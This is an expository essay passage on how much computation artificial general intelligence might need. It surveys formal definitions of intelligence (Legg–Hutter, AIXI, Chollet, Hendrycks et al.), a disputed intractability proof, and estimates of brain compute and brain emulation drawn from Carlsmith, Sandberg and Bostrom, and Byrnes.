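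The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The weights represent Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

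Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, because it plays chess superbly but can't learn even the simplest other game. A basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action, would score higher.

The formula is exact once someone chooses a programming language for measuring the descriptions. That choice can change which of two agents scores higher, though Legg and Hutter expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

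Legg and Hutter didn't know what a person would score, but suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The weights make it hard to locate human level on this scale. Suppose describing an office job as an environment takes 1,000 bits, about as many as 125 characters of text. Doing the job perfectly would then add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score, so an agent's score would barely depend on whether it could do the job.

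Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time out of the formula. The environment waits for the agent to move, so a machine that spends a century on each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves quickly. Some definitions do mention limited resources, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of them, including time. Legg and Hutter called such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They reasoned that if every real machine has limited resources, the definition needn't mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that its programs weren't intelligent. They also argued that a rat able to learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

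This supports premise 2 of the argument for a slow demonstration, which holds that what a system does shows its ability, however long it takes. But a measure that ignores computing time can't show how much computing power an AGI needs.

Υ also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the measure is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test avoids the problem by using a complexity measure that also counts running time. It consists of letter sequences of known complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with g and has a complexity of 12. According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the test got intuitively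 reasonable results. The test can therefore place people and machines on one exact scale, but that scale measures only how well they solve sequence puzzles.

### AIXI and its price

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible Υ. At each turn it considers every environment that could have produced what it has seen so far and weights each by its simplicity. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since it depends on K. Legg and Hutter say that even if K were available, the rest of the calculation would be infeasible in practice.

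Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per action. It works as follows:

1. Go through every possible proof up to a chosen length, and keep each program for which there is a proof that it never overestimates its own future reward.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than *l* bits.
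3. Run each remaining program for up to *t* steps. Each one proposes an action and gives an estimate of the reward it will earn.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, observe the result and return to step 3.

The proofs in step 1 stop a bad program from being chosen because of an inflated estimate. Hutter proved that, on a related ordering of intelligence, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. He conceded that some good programs might not have one, and his theorem doesn't cover those.

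There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so each action takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. For programs of only 1,000 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. Even if every program ran for only one step, Colossus 2 at its estimated peak would take about 4 × 10²⁷⁹ seconds to choose one action. Checking the proofs beforehand would take far longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

A realistic program would also be much longer than 1,000 bits. The trillion-number language model from earlier sections has 8 × 10¹² bits, and at that length 2ˡ has about 2.4 trillion digits.

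This amount of computation follows from an exact theory of intelligence, and it would be sufficient if *l* and *t* were large enough to include some program that behaves intelligently. But nobody knows how large they must be. Hutter wrote that he didn't need to discuss what counted as reasonable time or reasonable intelligence, because his theorem holds for any limits. So anyone using the theorem to find out how much computation an AGI needs must already know the size and speed of a program that is intelligent enough, and that program would need far less computation than AIXItl.

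### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that skill and intelligence are different things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes the following to the score, which is an average over a chosen set of tasks:

**value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)**

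The last three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the part of that program's information that the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the program's information that the system can't get from its starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

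One of Chollet's examples shows how a program can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on the test. The task is to label numbers as true or false, and in training −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest program that fits this data labels only positive numbers true, so it fails when the test includes −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the training examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly.

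Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. If priors and experience total 0.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second, their scores are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so the first is three times as intelligent on that task. A program with every skill on the list built in would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

This definition is exact only after someone has chosen the tasks, how much each is worth and how much skill is enough, and Chollet calls the last choice subjective. It also relies on finding the shortest programs, which no general method can do. To compare a machine with a person, Chollet says the machine should be able to learn the same range of tasks as a typical person, start with similar knowledge and reach the level of a human expert. Whichever of the two needs less experience to reach that level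 counts as more intelligent.

Chollet deliberately left computation, time and energy out of his measure, though he listed them as things other researchers might add. Two learners that need the same experience can therefore get the same score even if one uses a million times as much computation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a variant that divides the gain in competence by a combined measure of the data, energy, development and time used. Anyone applying it would have to decide how many joules are equivalent to one second or one training example, and different choices could reverse the ranking of two systems.

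It is also doubtful that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Levels, jobs and psychological tests

Forecasters and companies need something easier to apply than these formulas. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table of six levels, which run from "no AI" to "superhuman", where a system outperforms everyone. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Deep Blue reaches the virtuoso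 level, but only in the narrow field of chess.

According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), the levels were meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They make it easier to say which human level someone means. But they don't come with a fixed list of tasks, so two people could still disagree about whether a system had reached a given level.

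OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. The value of work also changes with its price, so if machines did all bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping would no longer be a large part of economically valuable work. If physical work counts, a computer would need a robot body to qualify. A machine that took a year to do a day's work would not outperform anyone, so a slow demonstration would not count as AGI under this definition, even if the work was excellent.

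Psychologists have studied general intelligence for more than a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated it largely without reference to psychologists' work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities based on how people's results on many different tests vary together.

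They chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, and divided them into narrower ones with example tasks. The questions on common sense, for instance, include whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. A score of 100 percent means AGI. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 percent each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
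| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 percent on speed and nothing on storing memories would get nine points for speed, although it is hard to call something generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. This is a good reason not to read 57 percent as "more than halfway to AGI". The weights don't affect what counts as AGI, because a system needs full marks for every ability.

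The speed category complicates the argument for a slow demonstration. It covers reading speed, reaction time and how fast a system can move a mouse pointer. A system that did everything else perfectly but ran 1,000 times too slowly could score little more than 90 percent. It would probably also lose marks on the auditory tasks, which include holding a conversation without long delays. Moving the same program to faster chips would raise its score, so by this definition a program can be an AGI on one computer and not on another. Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on which computer runs the program.

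Hendrycks and colleagues still don't give an amount of computation, because nobody knows how many operations a program would need to get full marks. Their definition is also less exact than the table suggests. They describe it as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't make clear whether a system qualifies if it shows its abilities only when someone prompts it.

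Legg and Hutter had raised a more basic objection to using human tests in this way. A test designer can assume that a person who solves number puzzles and verbal analogies has a general ability behind those skills, but a computer might have only a separate program for each type of question and be almost useless outside the test. McCarthy similarly pointed out that the number of digits a child can repeat is a useful indicator of the child's other abilities, whereas any computer can repeat a long list of digits.

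Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting assessors bring in new tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. But assessors who use different tests may give the same system different scores. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from human psychology. It proposes a taxonomy of the mental abilities an AGI should match, as a step towards measuring progress with better evidence.

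### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

None of these definitions gives the minimum computation an AGI would need. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating a human-like system by learning from data is intractable, which means that the computation needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that it soon becomes unmanageable. If they are right, larger data centers will not be enough. An abstract for one of van Rooij's talks, published by MathPsych, calls any AI systems that people create in the short run "at best decoys".

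They formalised the task as a problem, AI-by-Learning. The learner receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them. It must produce a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behavior for new situations. The standard is deliberately low. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses would be suitable, a random choice is right 1 percent of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin. The learner also doesn't have to succeed every time. They argue that if such an easy version is intractable, building a truly human-like system must be at least as hard.

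The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a supply of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. This is known to be intractable, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains how the proof connects the two problems. In outline:

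1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings, with each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behavior".
3. If a short program can predict the labels, the method will find one that beats chance. If no short program can, nothing it produces will beat chance.
4. Testing the result on new strings shows which is the case, so the method has quickly solved a problem that has no fast solution. Therefore no such method exists.

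Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to step 2. The method in step 1 only has to learn from examples of human behavior, but the strings and labels in step 2 can come from any source that a fast program can sample. A method might work well on human behavior and fail on arbitrary strings. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn *every* pattern of this kind, which researchers already knew.

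He also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers can do. If we replace "human behavior" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs", no step of the proof changes, so learning to classify those photographs would be intractable, as would learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Programs can learn these tasks because the data have a structure that suits the learning method. Human behavior has a lot of structure too. For example, chess players make moves that follow the rules.

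This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, and Guerzhoy doubts that the proof would be easy to repair. One would have to describe human behavior mathematically, which nobody has done, and then show that it is as hard to learn as the worst cases. A defender could point out that people can follow complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message, whose results are very hard to learn from examples. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and the procedure might be much easier to learn from examples that included the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy also says that a repaired proof would have to account for methods that happen to suit human data.

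He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behavior is tractable. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives a more cautious version of the theorem, in which the difficulty holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That leaves open whether some particular kind of model could learn human behavior quickly. Even a sound version of the proof would apply only to learning from examples, not to a program that somebody understood well enough to write by hand.

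In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the stronger claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, however people try to build it. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behavior no model can capture, with or without a computer. If they are right, there is no point in asking how much computation AGI needs. Legg and Hutter had considered a related objection and replied that chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to compute, but that no known law of physics makes them uncomputable. Their reply answers the claim that such systems are impossible to simulate in principle, but not the worry that nobody will ever build an accurate enough model of one.

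### Whether anyone could write the specification in advance

The physicist David Deutsch believes AGI is possible, because a universal computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. But he doubts that anyone can specify AGI in advance. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he compares two requests a customer might make to a programmer.

Deutsch compares two requests a customer might make of a programmer. The first is for a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer can specify this by listing every temperature with its correct conversion, and any program that always gives the listed answers is acceptable, however it works. The second is for a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, good enough to publish in a physics journal. If the customer lists the acceptable explanations, a program that prints one of them hasn't created anything new, because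 the customer had to think of it first. Deutsch regards the ability to create new explanations as the core of AGI. He concludes that only the algorithm itself would specify this ability, but the algorithm is what the customer wanted the programmer to find.

However, a specification can be exact without listing the answers. "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is this 600-digit number" is exact even if nobody knows the two numbers, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. "Find a formal proof of this conjecture" is exact too, because a computer can check the proof. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't list the right actions either. It scores an agent by the rewards it receives in each environment.

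Deutsch's argument is stronger when there is no mechanical way to check the answer. Nobody has a program that can decide whether an explanation of dark matter is good, so the journal's referees have to decide, using much the same ability that the customer was trying to specify. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent would need to find good explanations to earn high rewards in many environments, whether or not anyone judged the explanations. That may be true, but their specification includes every environment a computer could simulate, so nobody can check whether a program meets it.

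Legg and Hutter didn't think this made a definition worthless. They compared intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians have defined exactly although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have constructed a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter preferred to define intelligence as well as possible and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. Chollet was less ambitious and said that his definition only had to be useful, not the one true definition. McCarthy's "Not yet" falls between Deutsch's position and that of Legg and Hutter, because he thought a definition had to wait until researchers understood more of the mechanisms of intelligence.

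Even if Deutsch is right, his argument is a problem for predicting how much computing power AGI needs, not for demonstrating AGI. Physicists could read a program's explanation of dark matter and recognise it as new and convincing without having specified it beforehand, even if the program had taken ten years to produce it. But an engineer deciding how many chips to buy has to estimate the computing power needed before there is any explanation to judge.

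## Estimates taken from the human brain

A close enough copy of a human brain would have general intelligence even if nobody had specified or understood it. To use the brain as a guide to computing power, researchers have to estimate how much computation such a copy would need.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts on the question, compares this task to working out whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. If a brick bridge already crosses the river, you can count its bricks and know that that many is enough. A better design might need far fewer, but you can't learn that by counting. If the existing bridge is steel, you first have to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. The brain is like the steel bridge, because nobody thinks it works by adding and multiplying floating-point numbers.

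Carlsmith asks only whether a computer could produce the right outputs from the same inputs, and leaves consciousness aside. One of his example tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to review a scientific paper within a week.

### Counting the brain's signals

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fiber that branches out to other neurons and connects to them at synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and changes in the weights are part of how animals learn.

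Carlsmith's preferred approach, the mechanistic method, estimates the computation needed to model these signals. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation is:

**FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike**

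| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The brain has about 86 billion neurons. A standard textbook puts the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, which makes 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ in total. The upper figure is probably too high, since AI Impacts estimates a total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

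The firing rate has better support. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for them to average 100, as some older estimates assumed. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

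The number of FLOP per spike is the least certain input. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that alone. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 leaves room for this and some other complications.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his findings, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little, because they are generally slower, less precise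 or less common than spikes.

Some evidence supports higher estimates. One research group trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and running such a network for every neuron in the brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The total also rises if the computer updates every synapse at regular intervals instead of only when a spike arrives. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every 0.1 milliseconds would take 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

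Other arguments favour lower estimates. Neurons are noisy and many may do much the same job, so modelling each one could be wasteful. Evolution was also limited to building the brain from living cells on a small energy budget, and it could never start over. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, but some experts he consulted disagreed.

### Three other methods

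The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so matching it would take 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

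Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, and so 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. These networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires. Although the retina is well studied, the newer estimate for it is at least 10,000 times Moravec's.

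Carlsmith also considers the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex were 1 to 10 percent of the brain and only recognised pictures, the whole brain would need 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and people recognise many more kinds of things than the network does. Any correction for these differences is largely a guess. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not much too low.

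The limit method uses physics to set a maximum on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat that depends on temperature. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies brain emulation, divided the brain's power use of about 20 watts by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit and got a maximum of about 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. The standard formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at body temperature, which would lower the maximum to about 7 × 10²¹.

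The brain is probably far below either figure. Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. The brain also uses much of its energy to move signals, which involves no calculation.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that signals cross the brain's connections between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. It found that a few computers managed about 1.7 billion comparable steps per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the brain to share these computers' ratio, and Carlsmith had not vetted the estimate.

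### Enough is not the same as necessary

Using these methods, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10 percent. These are his personal judgements, and he stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Neither number is the minimum, which may be tiny by comparison for tasks that evolution did not shape the brain to do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than a person. A superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

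But an AGI has to do much more than play chess. Christiano also expected that, for some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that could do everything people do would need nearly as much computation as the brain, even if most individual tasks needed far less. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, which seems hard to test without knowing the brain's methods.

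He also makes the large assumption that memory and bandwidth are sufficient. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100,000 GB, or the memory of about 350 Rubin GPUs.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory capacity and the links between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. In its comparison, El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, does about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

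### How much detail to copy

The computing power needed to run a copy of a brain depends enormously on how closely the copy has to match the original. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings. They estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last column of the table below shows how long a five-minute conversation would take at each level if Colossus 2 ran at 40 percent of its estimated 8-bit peak.

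| What the model includes | FLOP/s | Five-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 5 minutes |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |
| Chemicals taking part in the cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ | 30 days |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 8 years |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |

The times are optimistic, because the finer models would probably need more precise numbers, and far more memory than Colossus 2 has. Even so, the table shows that copying a brain to give a slow demonstration could be practical at the first three levels and hopeless at the last. In an informal poll, people at a workshop on brain emulation favored a level between the second and third rows, which differ by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith cautions that the attendees were unlikely to be a representative sample. He also thinks the roadmap's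 figures are very rough. The method the roadmap uses elsewhere would give 10¹⁹ for spiking neurons, not 10¹⁸.

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They quote the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, excluding the single-molecule level.

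Zanichelli and colleagues also describe what simulating neurons at different levels of detail involves. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest, treats a neuron as a running total that rises and falls with incoming signals and slowly drains away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. This takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model follows the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per simulated millisecond. Simulations that track every atom can cover at most a few microseconds, even on powerful machines, so the researchers don't expect anyone to run a brain that way.

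One estimate of what current hardware could simulate is based on the computing requirements of two whole-brain models. One used integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other divided each neuron into five parts and applied the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each part. In theory, a modern GPU could simulate a fruit fly's brain, a small cluster could simulate a mouse's, and a human brain would need a very large cluster, though no larger than the biggest AI data centers.

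Neither model includes the long-lasting changes in synapses that let an animal learn, so the resulting emulation could not form new memories. It would score zero for storing long-term memories on the test Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, and would therefore not be an AGI by their definition.

This is the specification problem again. To find out whether a detail matters, researchers have to leave it out and check whether the copy still behaves like the original, which requires a standard for what counts as behaving like it. So far they have benchmarks such as ZAPBench, in which a program receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds. A proposed alternative, the "embodied Turing test", would compare a virtual animal's behavior with a real one's, for example by checking whether an artificial beaver builds dams as a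 beaver does, but nobody has yet turned this idea into a working test.

The problem is milder here than for AGI in general, because experiments on a real brain can show whether a given protein changes what the animal does. The definition of intelligence can be argued about indefinitely.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how far researchers are from finishing those experiments. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the simulation project OpenWorm, told him that no model captured even half of the nervous system's behavior. Models with simulated bodies have since reproduced specific behaviors. Any modern computer can simulate 302 neurons in considerable detail, so a shortage of computing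 power can't be the main obstacle. Researchers know which neurons are connected, but they don't know enough about what each neuron and connection does.

More data may not be enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns, but these did not reveal how the chip processed information.

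### Simulations the size of a brain

Several groups have run networks with about as many neurons and synapses as a brain. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer, then Japan's fastest, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 percent of the number in a human brain, and 10.4 trillion synapses. The computer's 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time.

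More recent simulations are much larger or more detailed. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. It also gives the sizes of two earlier simulations, the Digital Brain and a mouse cortex that the Allen Institute, a US research institute, helped build. Futurism reports that a team has tested a network the size of the human cerebral cortex on JUPITER, a European supercomputer.

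| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | The 2013 team |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | *CerebroSim* |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | *CerebroSim* |
| Network the size of the human cortex | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Futurism |

The mouse cortex simulation has by far the fewest neurons in the table, but each is a detailed biological model. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ran it at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, Fugaku is capable of more than 400 petaflop/s, so the simulation used less than 2 percent of its top speed.

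*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports running a model of a small circuit in the cortex 22.7 times faster than real time. The model ran on Graphcore chips, which keep their memory next to the processors so that data travels a shorter distance.

The large runs show that existing machines can store and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain, at least if the neurons are simple. They also show that the slowdown can be small enough for a laboratory to test whether such a network can think. At the K computer's factor of 2,400, a five-minute conversation would take a little over eight days.

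None of these networks has shown anything like human intelligence, but nobody gave them the connections and weights of a real human brain. This result therefore isn't evidence that a brain-sized network can't be intelligent, or that the machines were too slow. Similarly, a computer with random numbers in its memory won't play chess, even if it is fast enough to. The 2013 team connected its neurons at random because it only wanted to test the limits of the software and the machine. Other models use brain scans, which show the main pathways between regions but not individual synapses.

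Thomas Nowotny, of the University of Sussex, made a similar point about the JUPITER project. He said that "we can't actually build brains", even if a simulation is the size of one. The simulations may also leave out some biological process that intelligence depends on, so we can't tell from their failure to think whether the cause is a missing process or the wrong connections.

Copying a human brain would remove the need to understand intelligence, but data is likely to become the limiting factor long before computing power does. Tracing every synapse would require images with a resolution of about 20 nanometers, or some 1.5 × 10²⁰ points, which would take up 150 million terabytes at one byte per point. Reconstructing neurons in young zebrafish recently cost about $100 each, and at that price the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The map would still lack much of the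 molecular information that determines how strongly each synapse acts.

### Whether a gaming PC would be enough

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, estimated that AGI would need much less computing power than these simulations suggest. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he put the probability at 75 percent that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI at human speed. He defined AGI as a machine that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that people have had about three years to make the machine more efficient after learning how to build one.

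The PC has an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a graphics chip that performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes started from Carlsmith's calculation and changed the inputs:

1. He used 10¹⁴ synapses instead of up to 10¹⁵, and favored the low end of Carlsmith's firing rates. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second.
2. He allowed one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100.
3. He thought that an efficient program would need perhaps 100 times less than this, because it could carry out the brain's methods directly instead of imitating neurons.

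Byrnes based his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on these changes. He said he was stating the factor of 100 without justification, but he illustrated the idea with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing the console perfectly required a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

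The example shows how much computation an exact copy can waste, but the people who wrote the more efficient programs knew what the console was supposed to do. Nobody yet knows which parts of the brain's activity an AGI could skip.

Memory is the more doubtful part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of useful information, or one bit for every thousand synapses. As a check, he noted that a person would have to learn 100 bits every second for 25 years to store that much. The graphics chip can read 10 GB from its memory 100 times a second, so he thought neither memory capacity nor bandwidth would limit it.

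In 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 GB, partly because of Kim Peek, a man who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75 percent, since he had allowed for errors of this size. But 100 GB is several times what the graphics chip's own memory can hold, so most of it would have to sit elsewhere in the PC and reach the chip through a slower connection. This may not matter if each thought uses only a small part of what a person knows. Byrnes thinks people work this way, because a friend often has to remind us of something we know before we see a connection that we then find obvious.

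Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, replied that the useful information in a brain is the wrong thing to measure. He argued that compressing that information would make it slower to use, so an efficient program needs something closer to the full set of synapses. He estimated that a brain-like model would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on graphics chips, because they reach their top speed only on dense matrices. It would also have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which is as much as 100 of Byrnes's graphics chips can read together.

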